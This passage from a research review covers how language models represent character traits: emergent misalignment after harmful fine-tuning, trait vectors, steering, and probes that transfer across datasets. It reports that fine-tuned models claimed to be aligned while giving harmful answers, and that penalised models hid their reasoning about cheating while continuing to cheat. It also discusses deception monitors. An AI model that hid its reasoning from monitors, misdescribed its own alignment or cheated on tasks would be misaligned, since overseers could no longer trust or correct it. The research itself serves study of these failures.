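The same reasoning gives a rough rule for predicting side effects. Suppose two traits have a correlation of r across the characters a model has learned, and vary by the same amount. If the training examples are evidence only about the first trait, a small rise of 10 points in that trait should raise the second by about 10r points. If the two traits were independent, r would be 0 and the second wouldn't move. Since models seem to exaggerate the correlations between human traits, side effects could be larger than we would predict from data on people.

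*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) provides some evidence that traits are linked in language models in human-like ways, though much of it comes from the models' descriptions of themselves. After narrow fine-tuning related to Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, the models' answers to questionnaires about those traits shifted, as did their empathy scores and moral decisions.

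The calculation above also exaggerates the effect of training. After thousands of insecure replies, the three-character model would almost certainly be malicious and would give harmful advice 60% of the time. The actual fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions and 6% on the larger set. Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to treat fine-tuning as purely an update on evidence.

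### Evidence for and against whole characters

The security-course control shows that the same behaviour can have different side effects, depending on what it implies about the writer. This is evidence against the idea that insecure code and harmful advice are simply linked habits, but it is compatible with a description in terms of traits. A model could represent the writer as malicious in one dataset and not in the other, so that only the first activates a malice vector.

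Nadaf's own version of this control also failed. In Qwen 2.5 14B, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on the insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% were misaligned after fine-tuning on the educational version. The effect may be too weak in this model to show the difference.

He also tested whether the link exists before any harmful training. He gave the original model the same response with two introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and compared the activations. The response was identical, so the difference should reflect who the model represents as speaking. The resulting directions for four unrelated topics overlapped by 0.51, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap and random directions would give 0.0008.

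When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so this may show only that preventing a model from learning that behaviour also prevents the broader misalignment. Adding the directions to the original model gave better evidence, because it made up to 45.4% of the model's answers misaligned without any harmful training.

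A third experiment supports the view that training examples act as evidence about the model's character. Nadaf spread the same amount of bad data over four topics, and broad misalignment increased by more than merging separately trained weight changes would explain. If each example only taught a habit on its own topic, spreading the data should have weakened the effect. The increase fits the evidence view because someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be malicious than someone who gives it on one.

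A model's character after harmful fine-tuning isn't always consistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description 96 to 100% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, legal advice or security advice always chose the aligned one, even though they gave a harmful answer to 65 to 97% of questions at least once in ten tries.

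Weckauff and colleagues conclude that harmful training doesn't produce a single malicious character. They also found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular, although that is weak evidence in a space with so many dimensions. Another possible explanation is that there is a single malicious character, and it lies about itself. Asking the models about the faults of a fictional AI that behaves exactly as they do might help to show which explanation is right.

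Harmful training also changes how models play characters other than the Assistant. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a questionnaire about morality as 100 different characters. GPT-4o normally chose an end of the scale 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code, compared with 48% after training on secure code. In all four model families, the characters' answers also became much less stable across repeats of the same question.

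Training on secure code caused much of this too, lowering the measure of stability by 60% on average, compared with 75% for insecure code. Still, the other characters should have stayed as they were if fine-tuning had changed only which character the Assistant resembles. A developer who extracts trait vectors before fine-tuning should therefore check that they still separate the same characters afterwards.

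Overall, the evidence favours linked traits over independent ones, but not a switch from one complete character to another. The fine-tuned models seem to combine features of several bad characters, in proportions that depend on the data.

### Behaviour outside any character

Predictions based on characters would fail if some behaviour came from elsewhere in the model. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model simulates characters much as an operating system runs programs, and only the characters have goals. At the other, the model has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character to play. For example, if training rewarded keeping users talking, this mechanism could learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention, even though no character had that aim.

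They give an example of how this could cause a trait measurement to fail. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the user still gets a false impression, but Bob isn't lying, so a probe for dishonesty might detect nothing.

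One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant doesn't write. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip, with heads leading to a task it likes and tails to a harmful one. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The version without later training usually gave the two about equal odds. This could mean that the model has goals beyond the Assistant, or only that the Assistant's traits leak into other text. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment settles the question.

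Later training also adds a few new features. In one study, under 1% of features were specific to the trained chat model. That is reassuring, but researchers may find and interpret features inherited from human text more easily, which would leave new ones underrepresented.

### A thousand dimensions

If all of a model's goals belong to its characters, a developer still needs to know how many dimensions to control. The different patterns of misbehaviour above rule out the easiest case, a single axis from good to evil. The hardest case would be having to set trillions of weights separately. In *Thousand-dimensional structure*, Africa and Irving conjecture that a developer would need to control about a thousand dimensions.

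The figure of a thousand is a hope, not an estimate from data. Studies of character space found far fewer dimensions, but they used too few characters to rule out a thousand. If the conjecture is right, developers could take much more care over each example, because determining a thousand quantities would require fewer examples than determining a trillion.

Africa and Irving give two examples of how a correction could push bad behaviour into dimensions that nobody measures. Training a model to ignore cues that invite flattery can make its written reasoning a less faithful account of how it reached an answer. Penalising models for reasoning openly about cheating has taught them to hide the reasoning while continuing to cheat. They recommend gentle measurement, which means not training directly against whatever developers use to monitor the model.

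Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Persona Unlearning* that a correction can look successful without removing a trait. They tried to make Llama 3.1 8B unable to be rude when told to be. One method cut the model's score for reproducing its old rude answers from 0.219 to 0.042, but the score for removing rudeness rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100, because the model was rude in new words. Another method scored 73.7 for removal, but its responses scored about 1 out of 100 for quality. Li and colleagues had to measure the trait, the old answers and the quality of the text to find both problems.

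A developer could also check how much of a change the monitored traits miss. Fine-tuning shifts the model's average activations by some vector, and least squares can split that vector into a part along the monitored traits and a remainder. In Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 independent trait vectors would explain about 24% of a random shift, so a much higher share would suggest that the monitored traits cover what changed. The remainder matters if steering the original model with it also changes behaviour.

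Even a list that covers today's models may not last. Africa and Irving expect the structure that comes from human writing to reflect human-level behaviour, so it must change in a system that becomes far more capable than people. They would rather influence where training starts and learn to predict how the model changes from there than correct the finished model. For links between traits, this would mean measuring the same pairs at many stages of training and checking whether the correlations at one stage predict the side effects at the next.

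## Testing whether a trait keeps its meaning elsewhere

Knowing how traits change together at one stage of training helps a developer only if they change together in the same way at the next. Similarly, measuring a trait in one setting helps in another, such as a new prompt, topic or model, only if the trait keeps its meaning there. There is some evidence that traits carry over, since the leading components of role vectors largely agree across models, and tone and concept features typical of one character also affect others. But a vector can have a different effect in a new setting, so a good test has to predict what the effect will be.

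### Borrowing a pattern from another model

A test of reuse has four steps:

1. Measure the effects of several traits in one setting, the source.
2. Use them to predict the effects of the same traits in another setting, the target, adjusting one or two numbers to fit a sample of target data.
3. Check the predictions on questions that played no part in the fitting.
4. Compare them with a baseline that only rescales, which means that it multiplies every effect by the same number.

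The baseline is necessary because step 2 uses data from the target, so the adjusted predictions may be good even if the source added nothing.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on prompts in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They used seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair being a base model and the same model after later training. A prompt described a person in one sentence, for example as someone who accepts moderate risk, and the model then chose between answers A and B to a question. The researchers varied 57 attributes, including risk tolerance, empathy, age and occupation. An attribute's effect is the change in the log-odds of choosing A when one value replaces another. An effect of 0.5 would raise an undecided model's chance of choosing A from 50% to 62%.

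They call the factor by which later training multiplies an effect its gain. Here is an invented example:

| | Effect before training | Effect after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Gender | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Shared scaling uses one gain for everything. The best single gain here is 1.41, which predicts effects of 0.71 and 0.57. The prediction for gender is nearly three times too large.

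Suppose a second model starts with the same effects, but training changes them to 0.6 and 0.4. If a researcher borrows the first model's gains and adjusts their overall strength, or amplitude, to fit the second model as well as possible, the predictions are 0.65 and 0.13. Shared scaling, with a multiplier of 1.12, gives 0.56 and 0.45, which is much closer. The borrowed pattern predicts worse because training didn't weaken the effect of gender in the second model.

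Zhou and colleagues fitted 171 gains for each pair, one for each attribute in each of three kinds of question (opinions, decisions and social judgments). They used 181 questions for fitting and 45 new ones for testing. Training changed effects unevenly. In OLMo 3, its first stage strengthened 157 of the 171 effects but weakened the effect of gender on all three kinds of question. Predictions with separate gains accounted for a larger share of the effects' total squared size than predictions with shared scaling, by 3.1 percentage points in OLMo 3 and 1.3 in Qwen 2.5. In the other five pairs, the improvement was not significant under the strictest test.

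Applying each of the seven pairs' gains to the other six gives 42 transfers. When only the amplitude of the borrowed gains could be adjusted, they did worse than shared scaling in 40 transfers, significantly so in 29, and the median loss was 1.9 points. A version with two adjustable numbers, which could flatten the borrowed pattern towards a single gain, had no significant losses, but its median improvement over shared scaling was only 0.03 points.

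The result held with a chat format, a reversed order of answers or a different set of questions, with at least 28 significant losses and no significant gains each time. Errors in estimating the source gains typically explained only 8% of the shortfall. The borrowed patterns contained some information, since they usually did better than versions with the attributes shuffled, but the difference was significant in only seven transfers. The 42 transfers are not independent, because they reuse the same seven pairs, two of which share a base model.

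A single multiplier, applied to a model's own effects before training, already accounted for 62 to 79% of the squared effects after training. The 40 losses out of 42 show only that the uneven part of training's effect, which was worth about 3 points at most, failed to transfer.

Another of the study's comparisons, closer to ordinary reuse, multiplied the effects measured in one trained model by a single number to predict the effects in another. The median share explained was 47%, with a range of 38 to 70%. The best result came from predicting Llama 3.1 from Tülu 3, which developers trained from the same base model. Different models therefore respond to the same descriptions in partly similar ways, but a model's own earlier version nearly always predicts its effects better.

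### Changing the prompt

Reuse across prompts worked better, but how well depended on what changed. Zhou and colleagues tested six of the pairs with a new wording that described the person in the third person. In all six, learning new gains for it beat reusing the old ones with one amplitude. When only the four worked examples before the question changed, the old pattern of gains still beat shared scaling in four of the six pairs.

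Changing the country context did even less harm. The researchers measured 16 psychological, value and emotional attributes, which are closer to character traits than most of the 57, in prompts that mentioned one of five countries. A pattern learned in one country's context improved on shared scaling by 0.71 to 2.55 points in all five models. Learning a new pattern improved on it by 0.83 to 2.65 points, so reusing the old one lost very little. All the prompts were in English, though, and mentioning a different country was probably a milder change than translating them.

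High similarity between two patterns of gains was a poor sign that one could be reused in place of the other. The gains under the old and new prompts had similarities of 0.97 to 0.99, but these fell to 0.15 to 0.63 once the researchers subtracted the patterns' shared mean. Suppose the old gains for two attributes are 1.1 and 0.9, and the new ones are 0.9 and 1.1. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, although the attributes have swapped places. Even when scaled by the best amplitude, the old pattern gives about four times the squared error of using a gain of 1 for both attributes. Similarity between trait vectors can mislead in the same way if they all contain a large common part.

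Rewording changed the pattern of the effects as well as their strength. In a test on trained models alone, the researchers used the effects under one wording, unchanged, to predict those under another. This accounted for 69 to 81% of the squared effects in five of the six models. Learning a separate gain for each attribute and kind of question improved the prediction in all six, and in four of them it did significantly better than a single multiplier. In OLMo 3, for example, a single multiplier left the share at 70%, while separate gains raised it to 75%. In Qwen 3, most of the change was in strength. The unchanged effects accounted for only 28%, but a single multiplier raised that to 81%, and separate gains to 83%. The unadjusted prediction alone would therefore greatly overstate how much the pattern changed in Qwen 3.

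A trait sentence also affected the base models much less when it was part of a long profile of an invented person. Its effect was 2 to 10% as strong as when it was used on its own. This may be because any single sentence counts for less in a prompt of several thousand tokens, and the study can't separate that from a real interaction between the trait and the rest of the profile.

These results all concern how descriptions in a prompt change a choice between two answers. Zhou and colleagues didn't extract activation vectors, and many of their attributes, such as age or social media use, aren't traits, so the study can't show that a warmth vector loses its meaning in a new setting. But a researcher could apply the same design to vectors by steering with a set of trait vectors on one topic, predicting their effects on another, and comparing the predictions with shared scaling.

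### Vectors outside the setting they came from

The existing tests of vectors are less strict, but some measure behaviour instead of a choice between A and B. *Persona Vectors in Games* extracted an altruism vector from Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to 50 moral dilemmas and used it to steer the model in six economic games. In one game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with a steering coefficient of 3. The vector came from questions about topics such as charity and helping coworkers, so its effect on how the model divides money is good evidence that it carries over to a different setting. Subtracting the vector worked less well, and coefficients below −2 made the model more generous in two of the games.

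In a game where the other player had previously betrayed the model's trust, a forgiveness vector still made the model sound forgiving but no longer made it act that way. With stronger steering, the judge rated the answers as more forgiving, but the model trusted the player with less money and talked about rebuilding confidence through small amounts, such as $30. A test of reuse that scored only tone would have missed this. The study covers one small model, and the judge that rated the answers also helped to build the vectors.

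The same vector may not work equally well on the model's own behavior and on its expectations of others. When the model predicted how generous another player would be, a vector built from expectations about other people changed its predictions more than the original altruism vector did.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether a steering vector derived from medical questions also works on other topics. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen 2.5 14B to give unsafe advice, then subtracted its average activations on safe answers from those on unsafe answers to the same medical questions. Steering the original model with this vector also produced unsafe advice on subjects other than medicine, mostly when they added it at middle layers. The strength of the link between topics can depend on the model. After fine-tuning on unsafe sports advice, the line relating unsafe sports advice to unsafe medical advice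 had a slope of 0.16 in OLMo 3, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 in the other four models.

Vectors can also still work after much more training. Those from early in OLMo 3's training still steered the finished model. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that different ways of prompting for a trait produced vectors that all steered successfully but emphasised different facets of it. So a successful transfer doesn't guarantee that the trait means exactly what it did before.

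### A character and a task

Asking for a haiku as Karl Marx combines a character with a task. If the character's part of the activations keeps its meaning, we should be able to measure it with one task and add it to another. *As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) applied the four-condition test to prompts instead of vectors, using a neutral person with a neutral task, the character alone, the task alone, and both. Subtracting the neutral activations from the other three gives a character effect, a task effect and a joint effect. The character and task effects should add up to the joint effect.

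Near the start of the answer, the effects of character and task roughly add up. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, Xu tried 12 combinations of four famous characters and three tasks. At layer 14, the cosine similarity between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects was 0.87 at the last token of the prompt and 0.94 at the first token of the answer. With 48 combinations of longer character descriptions and more varied tasks, the figures were 0.82 and 0.88. These similarities are inflated because all the effects subtract the same neutral activations. Even four unrelated sets of activations would give about 0.58. A similarity of 0.82 also means that the sum, however well scaled, misses about a third of the joint effect's squared length.

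Xu then replaced the model's activations at a single position with the predicted sum and used KL divergence to measure how much its next-token probabilities changed over ten tokens. KL divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical, and Xu treats values up to about 0.1 as nearly unchanged. At the last token of the prompt, the median across the 12 combinations was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10, 0.37 at layer 14 and 1.37 at layer 18. The sum is therefore a good substitute only in the early layers. Two small Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

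But a further test suggests that the early-layer figures may flatter the sum. Xu looked for words typical of each character, such as "scalability" for an engineer, in 24 longer answers:

| Condition | Answers with a typical word |
|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 16 |
| Predicted sum inserted | 14 |
| Character effect subtracted | 15 |
| No character in the prompt | 1 |

Subtracting the character's effect did no more harm than inserting the predicted sum, so this test couldn't have detected a bad prediction. The description was still in the prompt, so the model could reread it while writing each token. Rereading it could also correct for a poor substitution in an early layer and make the KL divergence misleadingly small.

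To prevent this, Xu deleted the description and inserted the predicted sum into a prompt about "a thoughtful person". The median divergence from the real character's answer fell only from 3.05 to 2.84. Inserting the exact activations from the full prompt lowered it only to 2.64, so an error in the addition can't be the main problem. The activations at one position don't contain the whole character. This result doesn't rule out ordinary steering, which adds a vector at every new token.

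### Probes in persona coordinates

A probe trained to detect lying in one dataset may fail on another because it has learned something specific to the first, such as its question format. If characters share a space, describing each response by its position in that space might remove such details and keep the trait. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested this, mainly on Llama 3.2 3B, in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*

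They had the model play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. They built a role vector for each character and for the default Assistant, then computed the principal components of these vectors. They did the same with five sycophantic and five non-sycophantic characters. In both cases, the first component cleanly separated the characters with the trait from those without it, and the Assistant lay near those without it.

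The researchers then collected the model's activations on ten datasets, five about deception and five about sycophancy, and reduced each response to its position on the first three components. They trained a probe on these three numbers from one dataset, tested it on the others, and compared it with a probe trained on the full activations.

The three-number probes did better than the ordinary probes on most pairs of different datasets, with the largest gains where the ordinary probes had transferred badly. They often did worse when trained and tested on the same dataset, and on a few pairs where the ordinary probes already transferred well. We would expect this if the components discard details that help within one dataset but not elsewhere. A developer may therefore prefer the ordinary probe when they know exactly what data a monitor will receive, and the three-number probe otherwise.

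Sycophancy was less unified than deception. Its datasets formed two groups, and probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. The coordinates improved transfer between the groups but did not remove the division. This fits the evidence that sycophancy has several forms and suggests that the trait may be too broad to keep one meaning everywhere. Mahadik and Skapars also built a joint space from the deceptive and sycophantic characters, which helped probes trained on one behaviour detect the other.

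The evidence is still limited because the only other model tested was Llama 3 8B and some test sets had as few as 22 examples. Nearly all the deceptive characters mislead by leaving things out, so a space built from them might be worse at detecting invented facts. The study tests whether a trait can be read elsewhere, but a direction that works well for reading a trait may work poorly for steering it.

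### Traits that depend on the situation

Even a perfect probe for warmth would measure different amounts of it in the same character at different times. Harry and Feng argue that this variation is a basic problem for simulated people. They treat a person's identity as a state that the situation brings out, together with its social norms, so someone can be an employee in a meeting and a joking friend at dinner. In their example, a resident who distrusts the city authorities ignores a flood warning sent by text but leaves at once when a neighbour knocks. A profile listing "distrusts authorities" would predict that no warning works.

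Harry and Feng also offer a proof that a fixed profile can't reproduce how a particular person responds to particular situations, beyond what is typical of that kind of person. The model sees only the profile and the situation, so if neither contains information about the person's individual reactions, the model's answers can't be correlated with those reactions, however large the model is. The proof is correct but depends heavily on that condition. A profile that describes a head nurse as warm to patients and strict with staff already contains some of that information. Harry and Feng accept that the condition is harder to defend for detailed profiles than for sparse ones.

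Their figures for real people come from a dataset in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026). It contains three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, each post from a different community. GPT-4o answered questionnaires as if it had written each post, which produced scores on 26 dimensions, including the Big Five. Differences between posts by the same person accounted for 72% to 74% of the variation in scores, and differences between people accounted for the rest.

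Those percentages include errors in the scores and may reflect very little about people. If the scores were pure noise, people's three-post averages would still differ, with one-third the variance of single-post scores. Without a correction, the share between people would then be (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 25%, which is very close to the reported figures and would explain why traits as different as agreeableness and attitudes to gambling gave almost the same result. With a correction, Harry and Feng put the share between people at only about 1% for the Big Five.

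Harry and colleagues argue that noise doesn't explain their result, because two methods of extracting features from the posts gave similar shares. But pure noise would also give similar shares under both methods, and the two methods' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. The idea that most variation is within people has stronger support from the psychological studies that Harry and Feng cite, in which researchers repeatedly recorded people's behaviour in everyday life.

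Harry and Feng compared fixed profiles with their own method, which first chooses an identity for the situation and then has Claude Haiku 4.5 act it out. In the Reddit data, differences between people accounted for 80 to 91% of the variation with fixed profiles, 29% with the new method, and 1% among the real people. The new method was closer to the real figure than fixed profiles were, but random answers would be closer still. Neither method reproduced individual reactions, and average correlations were at most 0.03.

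They also simulated a survey about advertisements for a clinical trial, in which one advertisement's effect depended on people's trust in the health system. Fixed profiles matched the direction of five of the six published effects. Adding one sentence about the advertisement's theme reduced the number of matches to zero, and the new method matched two. So the effect of a stated trait such as distrust can depend on details of the prompt that shouldn't matter.

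A trait can be real even if a person's behavior varies from moment to moment. Whole Trait Theory, developed by the psychologist William Fleeson and colleagues, describes a trait as a distribution of states around a stable level. Suppose people's typical warmth varies with a standard deviation of 1, and each person's warmth varies around that level with a standard deviation of 2. Then 80% of the variation is within people, and the correlation across people between warmth on two random occasions is only 0.2. But averages over two separate sets of 20 occasions correlate at 0.83, so someone can be cold on many occasions and still be reliably warmer on average than someone else.

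Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave models identical personality prompts in four settings: breaking the ice, negotiating, making a group decision and showing empathy. The models' language, behaviour and emotional tone differed between settings. They point out that this could be inconsistency or the kind of adaptation that people show, and they favour the second explanation.

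A trait vector can keep its meaning across contexts even when the amount of the trait changes. A tutor may be warmer with a struggling pupil than in a staff meeting, and the same warmth vector can describe both. Reuse fails only if adding the vector no longer produces warmth. A fixed steering coefficient is still a poor model of such a tutor, because it adds the same amount of the vector in every context. The system in *PERSONA* chose new coefficients before each reply, which is closer to treating a trait as a distribution of states.

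Repeating the measurements would help separate adaptation to the situation from noise. A researcher could put several characters through the same 20 situations twice, with fresh wording the second time, and score each answer for warmth. If a tutor character is warmest with struggling pupils and coldest in staff meetings both times, the variation is part of the character. If its average stays the same but the pattern across situations changes, only its general level of warmth is stable, and a single coefficient describes its warmth about as well as anything could.
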